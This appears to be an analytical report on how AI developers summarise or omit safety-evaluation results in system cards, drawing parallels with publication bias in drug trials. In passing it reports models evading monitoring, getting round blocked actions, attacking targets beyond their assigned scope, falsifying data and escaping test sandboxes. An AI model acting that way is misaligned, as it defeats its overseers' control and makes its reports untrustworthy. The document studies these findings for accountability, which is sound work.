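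Anthropic made the same finding sound milder. The institute called the increase "noteworthy", although it was unsure what the increase meant for real use. In its list of key findings on alignment (how well a model's conduct matches its developer's intentions), Anthropic says Mythos 5 is "somewhat more vulnerable" to this technique. The executive summary omits the result and describes the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and slightly behind Mythos Preview's. In the text of its launch post, Anthropic kept only the comparison with Opus 4.8.

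Simula's remaining example is a decline in how the models handle conversations about self-harm. Anthropic reports "some regressions" in the executive summary, but the scores behind that statement are inconclusive. In long conversations without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, Mythos 5 responded appropriately 54% of the time (margin of error ±14 points), compared with 70% (±13 points) for Mythos Preview. If these are 95% margins and the samples were independent, the true change could be anything from a 35-point decline to a 3-point improvement.

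Anthropic's specialists also reviewed the responses and judged the new model slightly weaker, which supports the word "regressions". The numbers were still uncertain, but Anthropic put this unfavourable result in its summary, which is the opposite of what critics suspect developers of doing. It also included the doubt about its CB-2 verdict and a warning that Mythos 5's written reasoning is harder to interpret than that of earlier models. In the Mythos 5.1 card's summary, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made the company less certain.

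Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, although the overview does not identify them. It concluded that the problem affects the whole industry. It rated Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and Google for comparing its models with competitors' and for disclosing contaminated tests.

Anthropic also checked its own reporting by giving Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment chapter and access to many internal discussions, then asking whether the chapter misrepresented those discussions or left out important concerns. In a short review for publication, the model concluded that the chapter was fair and covered every substantive concern the model had found. Anthropic considered the review broadly reasonable but "slightly warmer" than the model's accompanying list of possible concerns seemed to justify. It published the review without the list. The check did not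 cover the executive summary, which omits the sabotage and browser results.

### Three passages in the Astra card

OpenAI tested whether Astra responds safely to prohibited requests that combine text and images. It reports that performance "generally improved" compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, and that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". The accompanying text gives neither a margin of error nor the number of requests. Suppose there were 200, and the share of safe answers fell from 97% to 95%. That fall would not be significant, but the data would also be compatible with a fall of almost six points, which would nearly triple the rate of unsafe answers. OpenAI mentions significance only for the decline, so readers cannot tell whether the improvements were significant.

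Anthropic reported a similar result more fully in its June card. When the company switched on safeguards against prompt injection, the number of coding scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Anthropic gave both counts and a p-value of about 0.45, and explained that the rise came from scenarios in which one attack in 200 succeeded.

The second passage concerns monitorability, which is how well people or other programs can detect a model's misbehaviour, partly by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI says in the card's summary that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute tested some of the relevant abilities and found that Astra could probably use them to evade monitoring. But it did not test whether Astra succeeds, and it "makes no claims about the overall monitorability of the model". OpenAI leaves this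 disclaimer out of the summary, but the omission does little harm because the summary's claim rests on OpenAI's own tests and is unfavourable to the model.

The summary also omits a more important finding from the institute. In the summary, OpenAI says it has seen no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning in innocent-looking text, so the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But the institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning down, Astra can solve about half of the mathematics problems that take a person 31 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the equivalent figure was under four minutes. Contamination may have inflated Astra's result. If the estimate is roughly right, Astra can do fairly demanding work without visible reasoning, so the limit OpenAI describes is less reassuring than it sounds.

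OpenAI published the card on 3 September and added the third passage on 9 September, when it revised the alignment chapter to explain that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI had reported several tests in which Astra did nothing wrong. In one, a second model blocked one of Astra's actions, and Astra never tried to get round the decision, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs. But when the obstacle was an access error or similar system warning, Astra looked for a way round it in 19% of runs. That rate was far below GPT-5.6 Sol's 64%, but it shows that a clean result on one test can reveal little about another.

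The card's summary now refers readers to these limitations. OpenAI makes the same point about alignment on its separate safety overview page but leaves out the reference, so people who read only that page miss the warning.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was even more cautious about its own results. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days to test, and Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". OpenAI's summary omits the fall from 36% to 0.17%, although the result was favourable.

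The figure OpenAI used there is sounder. OpenAI simulated 54,218 tasks based on its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, which OpenAI summarises as roughly half of GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. A rough 95% interval for the reduction is 30% to 69%. The reduction was slightly larger when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested.

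### From card to press report

OpenAI's claim that Astra stays within its assigned task changed as people shortened it. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and planted forbidden targets nearby as shortcuts. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked these targets in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI warns in the card that this result is limited evidence about other tasks, because the test had only two such targets.

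The UK AI Security Institute ran a different test, using simulated exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute does not yet know how to interpret this result. Astra often suspected the environment was simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world.

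The card therefore contains a clean result from a narrow test and an unfavourable result whose meaning is uncertain. In the summary, OpenAI says Astra is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope" and leaves out the institute's test. The comparison may well be true, since OpenAI gives no GPT-5.6 Sol result on that test that would contradict it. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, goes much further and calls Astra "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world", but the card's alignment chapter compares Astra only with earlier OpenAI models.

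The day after the launch, The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, Astra "did not attempt to go beyond its authorised scope in testing". The claim is true of the test with planted targets but not of the institute's simulations, which the same card also covers. The article appeared five days before OpenAI added its warning about clean results.

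The press reported the decline in monitorability, which OpenAI did include in its summary. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reported that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and that OpenAI considered the decline serious. The Next Web wrote that Astra was harder to monitor when it "attempted to evade oversight", but did not mention that OpenAI had often instructed it to try. Two findings are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that journalists on deadline rely heavily on what a developer puts in its summary.

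Risk labels can also lose their qualifications. In its GPT-4o system card, OpenAI rated the model "Medium" for persuasion, but said it had only "marginally" crossed from low to medium risk, and only in text, since its voice results were still low. Samadi (2026) discusses this rating in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* and argues that readers are more likely to remember the category than the qualification. Here the label made the model look riskier than the detailed results did, so simplification does not always favour the developer.

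*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents from four companies and finds a common sequence. The company reduces its evidence to a label or score, ties that label to its own safety policy, supports it with selected tables and caveats, and presents the release as acceptable. Citing the policy can make the label look like the result of a fixed rule when it also depended on judgment. Because Samadi relies on close reading, the study can explain how a summary comes to sound confident but not how often this happens.

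### What a fair summary would keep

Publishing the full card helps only people with time to read it. Developers can reasonably reply that a summary has to leave things out, that readers want a verdict, and that anyone can check the full card. The *New England Journal of Medicine* gave Goldacre and colleagues a similar reply, but checking a 300-page card is even more work than checking a trial report. Samadi accepts that public documents have to be condensed, and asks only that readers be able to trace how a result led to the verdict.

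A developer can keep a summary short and still include whatever would change a reader's conclusion. If it reports a model's best result in some area, it should also report any clear decline in that area. Anthropic could have done this for prompt injection with one sentence about browsers. The developer should include any doubts about a verdict that it raises in the body, and the condition under which a number holds, as Simula's sevenfold figure shows. If it mentions a non-significant decline, it should say how large the decline could be. If it later adds a limitation to the card, it should add that limitation to every copy of the summary.

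OpenAI's summary leaves out that the UK AI Security Institute saw Astra attack targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 simulated runs, and that nobody yet knows whether Astra would do the same in a real system. Including both points would have added about 40 words to a summary of more than 800.

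## Results that are never published

Readers can check a summary against the full card, but not against results the developer never published. When publication depends on the result, the public record is distorted, a problem that researchers in medicine and the social sciences call publication bias. They have measured it best where they had a complete list of studies, including those that never reached a journal. Nobody outside the AI companies has such a list for dangerous-capability tests.

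### The file drawer

In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal named this the file drawer problem and described its worst case, in which researchers run many studies of effects that do not exist. At the usual 5% significance level, about one study in 20 will find an effect by chance. If journals publish only those studies, the other 95% stay in file drawers and readers see only false findings, even if every published study was honest and careful.

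Rosenthal also worked out how full the drawers would have to be to overturn a published finding. If $k$ published studies have test statistics $Z_1, \dots, Z_k$, the number of hidden studies that would make the combined result non-significant is

$$X = \frac{\left(\sum Z_i\right)^2}{1.645^2} - k$$

If five published studies each have a $Z$ of 2, it would take 32 hidden studies to make the combined result non-significant. This calculation assumes that the hidden studies show no effect on average. If researchers hide results because they point the other way, far fewer are needed. In this example, five hidden studies with a $Z$ of −1 each would be enough.

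### Antidepressant trials in a regulator's files

In the US, a drug company must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in an application for approval. It must specify its methods in advance and later hand over the raw data, so the FDA's files include results the company may not like. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues, including Rosenthal, used these files to find out what unpublished antidepressant trials had shown.

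Researchers looked for a journal article on each of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, which had 12,564 patients in all. If they found none, they wrote to the drug company before counting the trial as unpublished.

| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published, in line with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
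| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The questionable trials are the closest to inconclusive capability tests. Typically, such a trial showed no significant effect on its main outcome but significant effects on several secondary outcomes. The group also included "failed" trials, usually meaning that even an established drug did no better than a placebo. Of the 12 questionable trials, six were never published in a journal and six were published as successes, so readers who relied on journals could not have learned that any of them was questionable.

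In the journals, 94% of the trials looked positive, but the FDA had judged only 51% positive. Eleven articles presented a favourable result as if it were the main one. Nine of these omitted the disappointing main result, and two gave it less prominence. The drugs did work better than placebos, but the average effect was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. The unpublished trials had almost as many patients as the rest, so trial size does not explain the gap. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

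Reporting later improved, although negative trials were still about half as likely as positive ones to be reported accurately. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined newer antidepressants in a follow-up study, counting a trial as transparently published if an article appeared and agreed with the FDA. All 15 positive trials met this test, as did seven of the 15 negative ones. In the older set, only three of the 36 negative or questionable trials had met it.

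### What happens to mixed results

Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits's *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* followed 221 experiments, published and unpublished, from 2002 to 2012. All of them came from TESS, a US programme that runs survey experiments for researchers. TESS archives everything it runs, which made the list of experiments complete. It also reviews each proposal before paying for the work and requires a large enough sample, so the experiments were all of reasonable quality.

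The researchers classified each experiment as strong if the data supported all or most of its hypotheses, null if the data supported few or none, and mixed if the result was in between. Roughly 60% of the strong results were published, compared with 50% of the mixed results and 20% of the null results. With about 90 strong and 80 mixed experiments, the ten-point gap between those two groups has a rough 95% interval of −5 to 25 points, so the data do not clearly show that mixed results went unpublished more often than strong ones.

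Null results went unpublished mainly because researchers did not write them up. They never wrote up 65% of the null results, but when they did write a paper, its chance of publication did not depend significantly on the result. Franco and colleagues classified 26 detailed replies from researchers who had not written up their null results. Fifteen thought a null result had no chance of publication, and nine had moved on to other projects. One of the replies reads, "The findings were pretty inconclusive." The remaining two researchers had later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

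The comparison covers whether a mixed result was published, but not how it was described. The antidepressant trials suggest that the description matters just as much, because all six questionable trials that reached a journal were presented there as successes. A set of capability tests also gives a mixed result if some scores are above their indicative thresholds and others are below. If developers behave like the researchers in these studies, they will publish many such results but may make them sound clearer than they are.

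However, any bias would run in a different direction. A drug company hopes to find an effect, while an AI developer usually hopes its model cannot do something dangerous. The developer would be happy to publish null results, so selection would instead remove signs of danger and unclear results. The authors' loss of interest could carry over to AI evaluations more directly, because an unclear result is hard to write up whichever answer the writer hoped for.

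### Releases without results

The largest count of missing AI results concerns Chinese companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 by nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, reports that SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases. The result was available at or before launch in only nine of those cases. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

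These figures cover only published results, and the companies may have run tests privately. The count also begins two years before any company had a safety framework and gives every release the same weight. It probably includes many models too weak to be dangerous, so 3.6% is a poor guide to how often these companies publish results for their best models. The timing is more troubling because several of the nine companies let anyone download their models, and they cannot recall a model if a late test turns out badly.

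In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, released safety and security assessments of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated nine of them medium-risk and two high-risk. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out that the institute anonymises most of its results. An anonymised result shows that some model did badly, but nobody can use it to fill a gap in a particular model's record.

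Chinese developers may now be more willing to publish alarming test results. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state-run Global Times, describes one such disclosure by the developer MiniMax. The company said that its new model M4 had shown in testing and training that it could combine software flaws to escape a closed test environment and attack the company's own systems. MiniMax also said that it had restricted some of the model's abilities in the public version.

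Western developers have also released models without publishing safety results first. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider the model a frontier model, or one of the most capable of its time. This is a sensible reason if the company has already assessed a stronger model, but outsiders need at least one test run on both models to confirm which is stronger.

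Both companies have since published more. Google issued a separate report on dangerous capabilities for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and OpenAI published the Astra card on launch day. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which outside reviewers regularly grade AI companies, noted that xAI and China's Z.ai had begun to share more about their risk assessments. The reviewers still thought the companies' disclosures left out important kinds of risk.

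### Tests that outsiders cannot see

System cards normally accompany releases, so a model that a company keeps for its own use may never get one. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that such models can also go without outside testing, because a planned public release often triggers that testing. These models can still do harm. In 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI models bypassed restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

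Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some of its internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also answered a detailed questionnaire from METR about their models' capabilities, their internal use of AI and how they monitor it. Some of the answers contained information that was not in the companies' public documents.

Even a released model has many unreleased earlier versions that developers saved during training, some of which they tested. Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to check the records of these versions for patterns such as a worrying tendency that grows during training and then falls sharply. A card that covered only the final version would show a good result, but a reader who knew about the earlier rise would ask whether training had removed the tendency or only its visible signs.

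Readers also cannot tell whether a card lists every test the developer ran on the final model. Many unlisted tests are probably pilots that broke or measured the wrong thing, and a card full of them would be tedious to read. But if staff publish only the tests that gave clear answers, the published results will look more decisive than the full evidence was. This could happen even if nobody left out a test because its result was unfavourable.

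Outside testing does not necessarily solve the problem. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside testers' results most often appear in system cards, which often mention the testers only in general terms. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside organisations, and only three gave details of how the developer chose the evaluator, any conflicts of interest, or the terms of the contract. Without those terms, readers cannot tell whether the evaluator was free to publish an unwelcome result.

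Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators the same access to systems, staff and documents as a developer's own risk assessors. Evaluators could then compare the tests the developer ran with those it published, much as Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files with the journals. Charnock and colleagues also recommend that evaluators control the text of their reports and publish at least quarterly, and that developers be allowed to remove only narrowly defined sensitive information. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such assessments.

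Early trials were small. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of its system for monitoring AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but could not query the model involved. Neither visit was an audit of unpublished capability tests. Developers may also hesitate to share records of these tests because a court could later force the evaluator to disclose them.

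### Evaluators that publish for themselves

Some outside testers already publish their results themselves. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a shared standard for evaluators, along with its own rules. It releases a report or statement alongside the developer's so that its findings keep their context. The developer sees the report first and can point out confidential business information, but has no right to remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio withholds something, it states whether the omission affects its conclusions. It also discloses who paid for the work and never accepts payment that depends on the results.

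SecureBio's work on OpenAI's o3 shows the value of a second source, because its harder virology test revealed an improvement that did not appear on the version used in OpenAI's system card. But SecureBio commits to publishing results only where it considers disclosure "appropriate", and some results about biological weapons should stay private. Testing before a release also requires the cooperation of the developer, who could refuse next time.

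The security company Gray Swan makes a broader promise. It writes its own benchmarks, runs new models on them and says it will "publish every result" in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had 78 model reports by early December 2026. Readers can partly check this promise because the list of benchmarks is public, so they can see which scores are missing. Many are. The report on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and the one on Google's Gemini 4 Neon has eight, while 54 models have scores for biological safeguards and only 20 for cheating on tasks. A missing score could mean that Gray Swan has not run the test, so readers still have to trust that it has published every result it has.

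The tracker's chemical and biological benchmarks measure how easily an attacker can get past a model's safeguards, whereas most capability thresholds concern what the model could do without them.

Government institutes can publish results that a developer does not. Z.ai published no results on cyber benchmarks for its model GLM-5.2, but CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated the model and published the results with margins of error. It found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable in this area as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026. However, institutes do not always name the models they test. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) notes that in 2024 the UK's institute tested four leading models and reported the findings without naming the models.

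Developers may not respond publicly when outsiders publish findings about their models. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and three other researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports by governments, universities and evaluation organisations, dated March 2023 to August 2026. Of these findings, 179 were of significant risk in identifiable models or developers. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented.

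A response counts only if the company describes a particular measure, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly links it to the finding. A company that fixed a flaw quietly, or credited the fix to its own staff, would count as having done nothing. Companies may have good reason to keep some fixes quiet, because a detailed description could help attackers. The 86% may therefore include warnings that companies acted on. Still, people who want to know what became of a published warning will usually find no answer in the company's public documents.

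### What silence can establish

A reader who finds no result for a model knows only that the developer did not publish one. They can call the result suppressed only if they know that it exists and that somebody decided to withhold it. Showing publication bias also requires knowing how the developer treats other results.

| What outsiders know | What they can conclude | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
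| The developer published no result | The public record has a gap | Evidence that someone ran a test |
| Someone ran a test, but the result is missing | A result may exist that readers cannot see | The result, and the reason for its absence |
| Another source reveals the missing result | The developer's account was incomplete | Evidence on whether it omits other kinds of result as often |
| A complete list of tests and results | Whether publication depends on the result | The reasons for any pattern |

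SemiAnalysis's count belongs in the first row. The antidepressant and survey studies belong in the last row, which is why they could measure bias rather than only suspect it.

Even where publication bias is severe, the fact that a study is unpublished is weak evidence that it found no effect. In the survey experiments, 22% of all results were null. Based on the approximate publication rates for each group, about 34% of the unpublished results were null, 35% were mixed and 31% were strong, so assuming that an unpublished experiment found no effect would have been wrong about two times in three. The inference is even weaker for the 813 Chinese models without a disclosure, because the survey experiments all took place, while evaluations of these models may not have.

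## Whether reporting is systematically selective

Every developer leaves things out of its cards, so one missing result is weak evidence of systematic selection. Several teams have counted what developers fail to publish, but none compared the omission rates for inconclusive and clear results, or for worrying and reassuring ones.

### What the audits counted

The most careful count covers three model cards from spring 2025. Reed and colleagues checked the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, the proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. For most tests, two researchers separately judged whether the developer had met each criterion fully, partly or not at all, and wrote down their reasons. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment.

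For 16 of the 23 reporting criteria, a developer at least partly met the standard on at least one test. Reports on individual tests usually met far fewer criteria. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long written questions on biological risk. Google met no more than 5 of 19 for any test.

No developer met the other seven criteria. None of the three published an example question, a full account of its elicitation or a concrete falsification condition, meaning a result, stated in advance, that would change the developer's conclusion. The lack of falsification conditions matters most for selective reporting, because without them readers can't tell which results left a verdict in doubt. OpenAI had indicative thresholds for internal use, and Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but neither explained what combination of scores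 would have led to a different verdict. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. They ask only for an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk, which the company could revise later.

The audit covered only three cards, which were among the most detailed of their time, so the rest of the industry probably did worse. It looked at tests with set questions in biology and chemistry, but not uplift trials or red-teaming. All three researchers had helped write the standard. It came out after the cards, so no developer could have followed it. The researchers had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

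Readers can be misled even when no score is missing, as an example from Reed and colleagues shows. Google reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six tests and compared them only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the others. (On one test the experts had faced a harder version, which makes the model look better by comparison.) Google had omitted the comparison readers needed to interpret the scores, and nothing in the audit suggests that it did so because the results were ambiguous.

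*Audit Cards* gave 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 a score of 0 to 2 on each of nine features. The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest for stating their limitations (1.30) and lowest for explaining how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). These scores measure how fully a report describes an evaluation, not the quality of the evaluation itself.

Seven of the 20 reports came from outside evaluators, including government institutes. These averaged about 1.0, while the 13 from developers averaged 0.8. Outside evaluators usually gain less than developers from a flattering result, so the difference would probably be bigger if self-interest explained most of the gaps.

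One of the ten experts interviewed gave more ordinary explanations, such as lack of time and a belief that the technical details were enough.

Omissions also cluster by company. The Future of Life Institute recorded which tests eight developers had reported for their main 2025 models in four areas: biology and chemistry, cyberattack, automated AI research, and deception or other misaligned behaviour. Of the 32 combinations of developer and area, 15 had no reported test. Twelve of those were from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, which reported no tests in any area. A company that reports no tests is not choosing clear results over unclear ones, so most of these gaps need another explanation.

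*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger audit, covering about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the entries, the source left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider both reported the same test of the same model, the developers gave none of these settings and the outsiders gave 16.6% of them. Part of that gap may arise because many outside results reach the database through evaluation programs that log settings automatically.

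Two of their other findings bear more directly on selection. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers can rarely check a developer's number against anyone else's. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. That leaves plenty of opportunity to choose a convenient number. But the 51.9% includes differences in either direction, and most of the database covers ordinary abilities rather than dangerous ones.

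### Verdicts without an argument

In June 2025, one critic argued that the developers' published results mostly did not support their claims of safety. OpenAI, for example, judged that its models did not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not explain what score would have been high enough. Anthropic reported, without giving scores, that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better on three simulated networks than an earlier model, which had already succeeded on two of them.

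The critic's other complaint was weak elicitation. On part of a test of AI research skills, an older Claude model scored 0.21 when Anthropic ran it, though it had scored 0.51 when METR did. Anthropic had warned that the two scores were not directly comparable. Google first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test in this area, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

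One example comes close to selective reporting. In its card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that a set of biology questions had become saturated and that it no longer considered the test a valid way to rule out the capability. In the next card, it reported that its new models scored below the threshold on the same test but did not repeat the warning, so readers could not tell from that card that Anthropic had already called such a result uninformative.

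People who replied to the critique disagreed about what it implied. One argued that high thresholds are reasonable because the tests require little long-term memory and no learning on the job, so models look more useful in them than they are at work. That may justify the verdicts, but the companies should have made that argument themselves, and the same person agreed that Anthropic had explained too little. Another, who had used a Claude model to find previously unknown software flaws, thought elicitation was even worse than the critic supposed. A third asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation.

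The critic also doubted that test results had much effect on what companies did. If that is right, companies have less reason to hide an awkward result, because they can publish it and carry on as planned. Poor explanation would then be better evidence of low effort than of concealment.

### How recent cards express doubt

More recent documents handle doubt in several ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tests behind each verdict separately from "additional informational assessments". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gives the verdicts. Meta (2026) rates its model Muse Spark 1.1 before and after safeguards. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, summarises Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes risks from malicious use and loss of control, but the Future of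 Life Institute found no classification of the model under a safety framework. Mowshowitz's blog review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) discusses Anthropic's card from November.

| Model and date | Verdict | How the developer handles doubt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | High in biology and AI self-improvement, Critical in cybersecurity | Separates tests behind the verdict from informational ones |
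| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Not over CB-2 | Describes weaknesses, but Mowshowitz found it unclear what score would change the verdict |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Treated as over CB-1, not over CB-2 | Gives the reasons for the CB-2 verdict in the summary |
| Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 | "High risk" before safeguards, "moderate or lower" after | Gives two ratings |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Over the cyber alert threshold, below the critical level | Uses the alert threshold as an intermediate step |
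| Grok 4, August 2025 | No classification | Publishes scores without a verdict |

The table is only an illustration, since six documents are too few to show how often summaries omit doubt, and several of these companies have since released newer models. Still, none of the six verdicts is "inconclusive". The nearest equivalents are "treated as over" and Google's alert threshold, and both record a decision about what to do rather than the state of the evidence.

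OpenAI's separate list of informational tests helps readers see which results mattered. OpenAI could also use the list to set aside awkward results, but readers could detect this by checking whether a test moves from one list to the other between system cards. So far, the list is evidence against OpenAI withholding inconclusive results, because it includes a test that a developer wanting to publish only decisive ones would have left out. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes this test, in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI built it from 21 unpublished results by seven academics. If OpenAI marked the predictions simply as right or wrong, a model with 11 correct would have a 95% interval of about 32% to 72% for its accuracy.

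Anthropic's November finding that Mythos 5.2 was not over the AI research threshold is harder to assess. According to Mowshowitz, who objected to the finding, METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. In September, Anthropic had based its verdict on Opus 5.5 partly on finding no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. If METR's estimate measures the same thing, it is inconclusive, because its range includes 2. In this case the doubt did reach the public, through METR's own report.

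A subtler form of selection would be to mention uncertainty only when a result is unwelcome. In the Opus 5.5 summary, Anthropic says that election integrity results were slightly lower than Opus 5's "but within the margin of error". In the same sentence, it says the model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts, without mentioning a margin. Similarly, OpenAI called only a decline in Astra's scores statistically non-significant. Yet Anthropic also reports several declines in the Opus 5.5 summary without softening them, including worse results on surveillance and influence operations. Two examples are too few to show a pattern, but anyone could test for one by counting how often developers mention a margin of error for welcome and unwelcome results.

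### Incentives in both directions

A verdict of "below" lets a launch go ahead without new safeguards, and developers launch often. Anthropic published cards for three major models in about ten weeks in autumn 2026. Outside testers also have little time. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), its testers received the model on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and sent their final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. A team on that schedule can rerun an automated test, but it hardly has time to organise a new uplift trial to settle an ambiguous result.

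When a safety report isn't ready by the launch date, a company may delay the report rather than the launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before its model card was ready, and critics said this broke commitments the company had made to the US government and at an international summit (Fortune, 2025).

Companies also have incentives to say they "cannot rule out" a capability. If a company states that its model lacks a capability and someone then uses the model in an attack, lawyers and journalists will quote the statement. A cautious verdict avoids that risk and can also suit the company's marketing, because a model that might be dangerous sounds powerful. A company that already has the safeguards can also avoid the expense of testing whether it needs them.

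These incentives could distort the record in the opposite direction by leading developers to report uncertainty where better evidence would support a finding of "below". That would harm people with legitimate uses for the abilities that the safeguards block, such as biologists.

Which pressure is stronger probably depends on how much the verdict would burden the developer, although the Astra cyber case shows that a developer can choose the more burdensome verdict. A fair test would need many more verdicts, including some where the same developer had similar evidence but faced different burdens.

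### Where the comparison with medicine holds

The best evidence that selective reporting can become systematic comes from medical research, and some of the same causes are present in AI. The organisation that runs the test often profits from the product, it can choose which of many outcomes to report, and most readers see only a summary. In medicine, these conditions produced large distortions even though many of the people involved were honest.

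The comparison with medicine is weaker on how results get published. A medical researcher with an unclear result has to write a paper and persuade a journal to accept it, and many never write the paper. An AI developer only has to add a row to a table in a document it is already writing. One of the main reasons results go unpublished in medicine therefore doesn't apply to AI developers, and they can't blame an editor for rejecting a result they left out.

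Inconclusive results affect drug companies and AI developers differently because they hope for different answers. A regulator that sees only inconclusive trials will not approve a drug, but inconclusive results can help an AI developer when its default verdict is "below the threshold". The developer then has less reason to hide these results and more reason to describe them as negative. On this reasoning, spin should be a bigger problem than omission in AI, which is the opposite of what drug trials would suggest.

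Doctors may prescribe a drug for decades, so later trials can correct an early mistake, whereas developers replace their models within months, often before anyone has gathered enough evidence to settle an inconclusive result. Finally, some biological and cyber results could help an attacker, so a card may have a justification for omitting them that an antidepressant trial would not.

### A study that could answer the question

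A study of selective reporting would begin with a complete list of the tests a developer ran on each model, including pilots and abandoned tests. An outside evaluator with the access that Charnock and colleagues propose could compile the list without publishing sensitive details.

One team would then classify each result as clear, inconclusive or uninformative, using a rule fixed in advance. They would see the number of questions, the score, the threshold and any known flaws, but not the developer's name or whether the result had been published. They would also rate how much the test mattered to the verdict. A second team, unaware of the classifications, would search the cards and record whether each result appeared in the summary, only in the body, or nowhere.

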